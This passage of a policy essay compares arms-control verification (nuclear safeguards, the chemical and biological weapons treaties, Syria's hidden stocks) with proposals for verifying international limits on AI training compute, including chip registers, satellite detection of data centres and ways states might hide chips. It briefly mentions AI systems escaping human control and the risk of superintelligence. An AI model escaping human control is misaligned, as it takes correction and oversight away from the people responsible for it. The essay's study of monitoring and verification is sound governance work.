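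Both conditions changed in the 1970s. Space stations and the American Space Shuttle could manoeuvre close to other objects and dock with them, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Satellites also gained many more uses. Militaries used them to guide conventional forces and watch the enemy's, and commercial operators sold satellite services to shipping companies and surveyors.

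In 1978 the Carter administration tried to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, although its officials recognised that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. They also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought the information disclosed during them could create "an unacceptable risk".

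The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 and two more missile treaties, with elaborate inspections, in 1987 and 1991, so bad relations are unlikely to explain why they didn't agree to ban anti-satellite weapons. It is harder to rule out that Washington wanted to keep the option of attacking satellites. The Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile, which gave it a motive to call a ban unverifiable. The records from the Carter years are better evidence that a ban was hard to verify, since that administration was trying to get one and ran into the same difficulty.

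Military and civilian long-range rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Spy satellites were also improving in this period, so the cause is hard to isolate, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the clearer distinction to differences in the rockets and launch sites. How easily peaceful and military uses can be told apart therefore depends partly on how governments choose to build and deploy a technology, and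 it can change when those choices do.

### Is nuclear technology easy or hard to tell apart?

Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology among those whose peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. They argue that the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and that a weapons programme follows the same path as a civilian one until the last stage. The more fissile material a country accumulates, the faster it can switch to making weapons. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

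On this account, the NPT could include inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector who sees everything in a power station learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or factories. West Germany, which played a large part in negotiating the inspection rules, worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But it worried only about secrets in nuclear technology, and its officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

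Klyman and Piliero take the opposite view, that a sharp line separates civilian from military nuclear programmes. As evidence, they point to American nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. They consider this line a major reason why non-proliferation has been manageable, and find nothing like it in AI, where a system that helps design medicines could also help design a poison.

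The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vaynman and Volpe describe the technology itself, and seem right about it. Klyman and Piliero describe what governments achieved by banning a whole step, including its peaceful uses. A country that has promised not to enrich uranium at all breaks its promise by building any enrichment plant, so an observer does not have to work out what the plant is for. The agreement, rather than the physics, makes the violation easy to identify. Where a country keeps the right to enrich, as Iran has insisted on doing, inspectors have to measure what the plant produces. A ban on enrichment is practical only if most countries can manage without enriching uranium themselves, and most can buy reactor fuel from someone else.

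### Computers and 3D printers are outside the data

The list of 24 technologies covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors, means of production such as manufacturing techniques, and technologies that only improve a weapon's performance or play a supporting role. AI chips and 3D printers therefore fall outside the study, and applying its results to them is an extrapolation.

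Vaynman and Volpe think including these technologies would have made their results look stronger. They would score most of the technologies as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they say no international agreements limit them. But they accept that this would prove little, because governments gain little from mutual restraint in such things and so have had little reason to seek agreements.

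Some agreements probably do limit these technologies. The study counts multilateral export controls on weapons as arms control agreements. If it also counted export controls on components, it would include CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which restricted computers and machine tools for decades. Export controls avoid the theory's dilemma because exporting countries police their own companies and need not open their laboratories to each other, but these controls do not bind the buyer.

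Even so, Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The signs that a system is military would lie deep in its code, so an inspector would have to examine how it works. But the same methods will be used in so many weapons and commercial products that governments will refuse to show them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI, since others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

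This reasoning is persuasive for a treaty that bans particular military uses of AI. It applies less clearly to a treaty that limits the amount of computing in one place, because a large data centre is visible whatever its owner uses it for. As with enrichment, governments could agree to ban installations above a certain size, whatever their purpose. The disclosure problem would remain, because inspectors would still be entering buildings that hold other people's secrets.

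### A worldwide industry under inspection

Chemical weapons are a hard test for the scarcity thesis, because if easy access made treaties unworkable, the Chemical Weapons Convention should have failed. The chemical industry operates in almost every country, the basic science is old, and many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas it had made itself on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

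Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, two more than the NPT. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same rules to every party. None may keep chemical weapons, and those that had them had to declare and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use by banning toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone invents it, whereas an export control list doesn't cover it until someone adds it. Separate lists, called schedules, determine what states must report and what inspectors may visit.

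| Category | Example | When a state must declare a site | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | Nearly always; a state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total | Always, for declared sites |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times those amounts |
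| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The thresholds rise as the chemicals become more ordinary, which keeps thousands of small businesses out of the system. Inspections also become rarer, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year for the last two categories combined. At that limit, a country with 1,000 such plants would have each one inspected once every 50 years on average, while the IAEA visits each nuclear location about twice a year. The chemical treaty covers an entire industry, but this breadth means much less certainty about each site.

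Vaynman and Volpe rate the military and civilian uses of chemical technology as hard to tell apart, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspecting them revealed little about other forces. Chemical factories did hold trade secrets, and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect them. Under the treaty's "managed access" rules, a company can cover up equipment unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors can also set their chemical analysers to compare a sample only with a library of relevant substances, which shows whether a banned chemical is present without revealing the company's recipe. These measures reduce the conflict between detection and secrecy enough for companies to accept inspections, though they don't remove it.

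A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on that country's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. On paper, this power is stronger than anything in nuclear safeguards, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that their accusation will fail, or that the accused country will demand an inspection in return.

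Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last munitions from these declared stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Their destruction is remarkable because any country with a chemical industry could acquire the technology.

But easy access is only part of the explanation. Only eight members had declared stocks to give up. Chemical weapons are also unreliable against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, already wanted to get rid of them. The treaty may have worked partly because demand for chemical weapons was low, as demand for nuclear weapons was in the many countries that could have built a bomb and did not. That still counts against the scarcity thesis, because these countries held back without any shortage of materials.

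### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything the government had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts.

Evidence of what Assad had hidden emerged only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed that dozens of undeclared munitions had been found. In August they verified that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In early November a team found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the newspaper's Arabic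 edition. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

Members of the OPCW had demanded a complete declaration from Syria for years, and the organization's report for late February to late March (OPCW, 2026) was its 150th monthly report on the country. Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Syria declared, but they could not find the rest without the government's help. The IAEA had failed in Iraq before 1991 because of the same difficulty.

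Some of Assad's attacks used chlorine, which isn't on any of the treaty's schedules and is used by waterworks everywhere to disinfect drinking water. These attacks give the scarcity thesis some support. The treaty bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but no system of declarations could have kept it from a government. The treaty worked better against specialised agents that armies had to manufacture and store than against chlorine, which was already widely available.

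Accusations of treaty violations extend beyond Syria. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026 by Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible for a 2018 nerve agent attack in England that led to one death, and says Russian troops are using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the treaty forbids. It is also concerned about allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. None of these cases required rebuilding a stockpile of thousands of tonnes. The treaty's success against large arsenals has evidently not extended to small quantities.

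Funding is another weakness. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that the organisation might have to cut core activities, including its work in Syria, because members were paying late. Homeland Security News Wire singles out the United States for late payment. Syria wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

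### Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly as many parties, 189 according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). It too defines its ban by purpose, forbidding biological agents in types and quantities that peaceful uses cannot justify. But it has no inspectors and no compulsory declarations. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The treaty's secretariat has four staff, one of them in a temporary post, while the OPCW employs about 500.

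The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections partly because of when it was negotiated. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when American officials doubted their military value, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. Negotiators settled for an uninspected promise to give up weapons that seemed to be of little use. The Soviet Union then broke that promise by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Russian government admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

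In the 1990s members tried to add a protocol with declarations and visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and its own defensive research. This case fits Vaynman and Volpe's description of the dead zone almost exactly.

However, the theory has trouble explaining why chemical weapons turned out differently from biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same scores as post-1953 biotechnology. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the military uses are hard to tell from the peaceful ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspection is tolerable. The same scores cannot explain different outcomes, so something else must separate the two treaties.

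Quantity is one plausible reason why chemical weapons are easier to govern by treaty than biological weapons. An army that wants to fight with chemical weapons needs many tonnes, and a factory has to make every kilogram from roughly as much raw material. Thresholds of 30 or 200 tonnes therefore make sense, even if they let small amounts through. Living organisms, however, reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have more than 16 million descendants after 12 hours, so a state can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a small sample. An annual balance of material would not reveal this, much as counting copies fails with a computer file. Inspecting the equipment reveals little either, since a fermenter can make vaccines one month and a weapons agent the next.

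Politics may matter as much. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, when relations between the United States and Russia were unusually good, while the biological protocol came up for decision under a US administration that distrusted such agreements. If that administration had accepted the draft, the biological treaty might now have an inspection system, though probably a weak one.

As far as anyone knows, biological weapons never became widespread, though many people had feared they would. Richard Guthrie, who has covered the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings for two decades, gives the treaty much of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But it is hard to establish how much the treaty contributed, because most governments may have had little use for weapons that could infect their own troops and citizens. Without inspections, it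 is also difficult to be sure how many secret programmes there have been.

### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention took up verification again in 2022, after a 21-year deadlock, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including scientific developments and international assistance, and decides by consensus. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

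The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an early version of its conclusions, proposed a second working group to develop ways of checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. The second group would consider compulsory declarations, visits, investigations of alleged violations and perhaps a new international agency. Its proposals would have to protect national security and intellectual property. It would normally report to the review conference expected in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect, so an inspectorate is not imminent. The draft also proposed increasing the secretariat to seven people.

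Even this has been hard to agree on. At the August session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. The Dutch diplomat handling the subject offered a compromise that took its topics from the treaty's first article. In a United Nations transcript, he listed them as prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the week, delegates had accepted almost all of that part.

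Export controls have been harder to agree on. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes and states that insist on their right to refuse a sale. The NPT contains a similar bargain, but the goods covered by the BWC are used in ordinary medicine and agriculture. Most delegations broadly support the draft. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC.

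When delegates left Geneva, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no paragraph counts unless the whole document passes, and any one member can block it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war and does not restrict who may possess them.

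## Checking a treaty on large-scale AI computing

A treaty that limited how much computing goes into training an AI model could use many of the same methods as nuclear safeguards. New AI chips come only from factories, where governments could register them. The largest data centres can draw as much electricity as a city, which would make them easier to find. Governments could then send in inspectors and check what the chips had computed.

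### What the nuclear record suggests

Baker asked in 2023 whether checking a treaty on large-scale AI computing would be harder than the checks states have already accepted for nuclear weapons. The study covers nuclear safeguards, the weapons limits agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and the bans on nuclear tests. Under the stricter weapons treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of the weapons covered and inspected the other's bases. For the test bans, a network of 300 stations detects sound waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions.

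The strictest weapons and test-ban checks, such as safeguards under the Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

Baker concludes that, if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of checking AI training on thousands of specialised chips should be no worse than problems they have already managed. For example, disclosing the locations of data centres seems a smaller concession than disclosing the locations of nuclear bases, as Washington and Moscow both did. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

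To prepare, engineers need affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments need a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly if they become more worried. Nuclear inspection grew this way. Safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker also warned that states would probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI, because AI security was a low priority for them at the time.

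### From the factory to the finished model

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspection does. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is not doing undeclared large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres.

A register would give each new chip an identity at the factory, so that inspectors could track it through packaging and sale to a particular building. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of the existing stock.

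Inspectors would then have to find the remaining data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers with no legal powers already do this by looking in satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then checking building and air-quality permits. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. By late 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The method doesn't always work, because some buildings have no obvious external cooling and the companies renting the chips inside are often secret.

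At each site, inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the register and leave cameras behind. Checking what the chips did is harder. In one proposal, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each. Inspectors pick a stretch between two snapshots, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the later snapshot. As in a nuclear material balance, they would also compare the total work declared for all jobs with the amount the data centre could have done, estimated from its power use.

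### Which checks are ready

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms from usable now to speculative. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people: whistle-blowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The table combines the main findings of both.

| Check | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
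| On-site inspection | Establish which chips are present | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Power monitoring | Show that a large computing site is running | Usable now, but cannot by itself tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Cloud companies' records | Show who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, for rented chips only |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Reveal violations that staff know about | Needs little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
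| Chip register and location checks | Show whether a chip is where its owner says | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Sensors and network taps on servers | Compare the work done with the work declared | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | Count the calculations each chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Confirm that a declared run produced a given model | Needs research |
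| Remote off-switches | Stop a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research, and many states would object |

The checks that are ready to use can mostly establish that a data centre exists and how big it is. Finding out what it computed without reading the owner's files depends largely on checks that are not ready yet. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tried to fool it.

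Meters inside chips would take especially long to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began now, this would happen in 2032 at the earliest. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to insist that every manufacturer include the meters.

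Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to see whether someone has tampered with the hardware, as they can with the IAEA's seals. This is much more realistic than making the hardware impossible to tamper with, but it works only if inspectors visit and governments take evidence of tampering seriously.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the research institute MIRI, is a full draft of such a treaty. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues believe that building it before then would probably lead to human extinction.

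One draft treaty would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which could last for decades. People could still use existing models.

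The draft treaty is strict enough that it would forbid a developer from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets during inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or expects a pause to achieve little, would probably want a higher limit, which would also be much easier to check.

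### How many chips would break the limit

The number of chips that a forbidden run needs is

chips = limit ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × running time)

An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 8-bit precision that most leading developers use for training. In practice, chips run below peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs, one H100 would perform about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds), and 130 of them would together reach 10²⁴.

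Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) imply that each chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system does the work of about 2.3 H100s. At that rate, 57 of the newer chips would be enough, fewer than the 72 in a single GB200 rack.

| Limit (operations) | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed for 90 days | GB200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the MIRI draft | 130 | 57 |
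| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 1,300 | 570 |
| 10²⁶ | Duties under a California law, SB 53 | 13,000 | 5,700 |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two other proposals | 130,000 | 57,000 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate of the world's AI computing power equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it knows about held 46 per cent of the world total on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the equivalent of about 10.9 million H100s is outside those data centres, with a range of 4 to 14 million. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate of the world total is older than the 46 per cent estimate and the total has been growing fast.

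Ten million H100s outside the known data centres could carry out tens of thousands of runs at the MIRI limit simultaneously, but chips outside those data centres aren't necessarily hidden. Researchers can trace chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s to the companies that own them, though not always to a specific building. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

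If 130 H100s count as the "significant quantity" of computing, a million chips are about 7,700 significant quantities. With a limit of 10²⁷, they would be fewer than eight. The million chips are presumably scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, and governments could learn far more than outside researchers by requiring owners to declare their chips. But governments would still have to reduce the uncertainty enormously to rule out a violation of the MIRI limit.

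Large declared sites pose the same problem as large plutonium plants. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. In 90 days at half speed, it could perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of that work, the other 1 per cent would be enough for more than 100 forbidden runs. An overall balance would therefore be of little use, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips individually or switch off those they could not check.

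### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They examined eight proposals and found that these deal mostly with monitored chips. They consider undeclared chips the weakest point.

Satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

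By the formula above, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Imagery alone might therefore support a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ operations, at least against a state that made no special effort to hide, but it would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues likewise designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but the MIRI limit applies to much smaller projects.

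The proposed way to find hidden chips is to combine production records, sales records, rewards for whistle-blowers and intelligence. If governments also tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because so few factories make the chips, and in the worst case governments could halt production. With new chips tracked, the hidden stock would stop growing and become a smaller share of the total. But as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

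### Training spread over many sites

A rule about large clusters of chips depends on developers needing such clusters, which is becoming less true. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two cases. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In decentralised training, volunteers pool their computers over the internet with no central coordinator, so a government may have no one it can order to stop.

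Rahman's modelling suggests that spreading a training run across clusters could undermine the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters. To counter this, Rahman recommends a chip register, limits on memory as well as speed, and whistle-blower programmes. Kryś and colleagues add that cloud companies should identify their large customers and share information so that they can recognise parts of the same job.

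Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the computing it needs. Rahman finds that it usually takes more chips, because chips at separate sites work together less efficiently. A register of individual chips is therefore more useful than a search for large buildings. Decentralised projects have also been small so far. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, volunteers had trained models with about 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and these did worse on tests than conventional models of similar size.

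### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Today 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is presumably part of the reason for allowing that many outside monitored sites. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in just under two years the same 16 chips could match the result of today's 10²⁴-operation run with 90 days of training. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they could reach that point in 11 months.

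If a treaty relied only on lowering its computing limits, they would eventually have to cover home computers, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

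The restrictions on research are the least convincing part of the draft. Inspectors can't count ideas, and a researcher can work on many of them with an ordinary computer. Governments have kept some nuclear research secret for decades, but they funded most of it themselves. AI research is spread among companies and universities in many countries, and much of it is already public. Yet Scher and colleagues seem right that limits on chips alone would not last. A treaty without research restrictions would gain its supporters some years at most, and they would need a plan for using that time.

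### Ability gained after training

A limit on training also does not cover abilities that a model gains in use. Many current models give better answers when they do more computing on each question, and companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, a treaty must also control the use of models, which would be more invasive. They propose stopping before that point, but nobody can reliably predict where it lies.

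Governments could also regulate how companies divide up their computing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring a company to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it opens to scrutiny, which would leave little for using its best models to build better ones. Auditors inside the company would check the split. They could measure the computing used for each activity more easily than the danger of a particular model, though they would have to judge what counts as safety research.

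### Auditors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the idea of auditors much further and argues that governments need no new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code, work logs and computing records. They could also walk around the data centres and question staff.

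Most AI companies already keep detailed logs of experiments and computing jobs, so inspectors would not have to build a monitoring system. They could start with the largest jobs and use AI to search the records. They could also enforce rules that a chip meter could not, such as a limit on how long AI systems may work on AI research without human supervision.

One objection is that inspectors would learn everything a rival wants to know. AI Frontiers replies that this would change little, because AI companies are already so easy to spy on. That may be true of many secrets, but a government that suspects theft can still try to prevent it, and agreeing to hand over the same information is politically very different. The essay also compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. Those inspections mostly involved simple measurements, according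 to Baker, and inspectors did not get to read the weapons' designs.

Access to the leading companies would also leave a lot unchecked. Epoch AI says that much of the world's AI computing power serves users other than the top AI developers, although the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic could rise considerably. A government could cheat by setting up a secret project elsewhere, as Iraq did while inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites. AI Frontiers proposes guarding against this with chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, so its plan depends on finding hidden chips as much as the others do.

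Still, company access is probably the best option for the next few years. It could be effective against companies that cut corners without their government's help, and it would give both countries practice in inspection while engineers developed less intrusive methods.

### Washington, Beijing and the AI companies

Pressure to slow AI development grew in 2026, partly from within the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for controlling the pace of AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No company wants to slow down alone and let less cautious rivals overtake it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies therefore want rules that bind all of them at once, with government backing and a way to verify that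 everyone has slowed down.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed American legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous training runs, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei does not support a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

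Amodei proposes domestic laws, but they could provide the limited first system that Baker recommended. Evaluators who had spent a few years inside American companies would know what an inspector needs to see, and the United States would have something to offer China in return for similar access.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said afterwards that "joint guardrails" were needed, without saying what they would be, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government's written statement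 mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America.

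## What governments can do when access cannot be limited

A treaty on large data centres would do nothing about AI models that people have already downloaded. When a dangerous capability is that easy to get, governments can still prepare for its misuse, control something else an attacker needs, or agree on how states may behave. Some researchers think it is too early to give up on limiting access, and that governments should keep trying to deny dangerous AI to terrorists.

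### Preparing before a capability spreads

Leading AI companies usually have a new capability some time before anyone can download it or afford to reproduce it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have limited time to prepare.

The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast the capability, possibly before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can make it start earlier through better testing, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, and make it end later by delaying open-weight releases. Toner supports both measures and values the current practice in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow later.

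If open models trail the leading models by only four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, governments have to gain much of a useful buffer by forecasting capabilities before they appear. A software company may fix a flaw within weeks, but developing a universal flu vaccine, as Toner suggests, would take years. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

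Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also does not cover AI systems that escape human control.

### Making attacks fail and limiting the damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to climate policy, in which governments build flood defences as well as cutting emissions. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against those that happen anyway, and remedying the damage. The table applies these categories to hacking and to attacks with pathogens. The hacking examples come from that paper, and most of the pathogen examples come from Toner.

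| Aim | Hacking a power grid | Releasing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make an attempt harder or riskier | Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders | Checks on who buys DNA and dangerous materials |
| Defend: make the attempt fail | AI tools that find flaws, shared warnings about attacks | Protective equipment, vaccines that work against many viruses |
| Remedy: limit the damage | Spare capacity, rapid repair, compensation | Disease monitoring, treatments that factories can scale up quickly |

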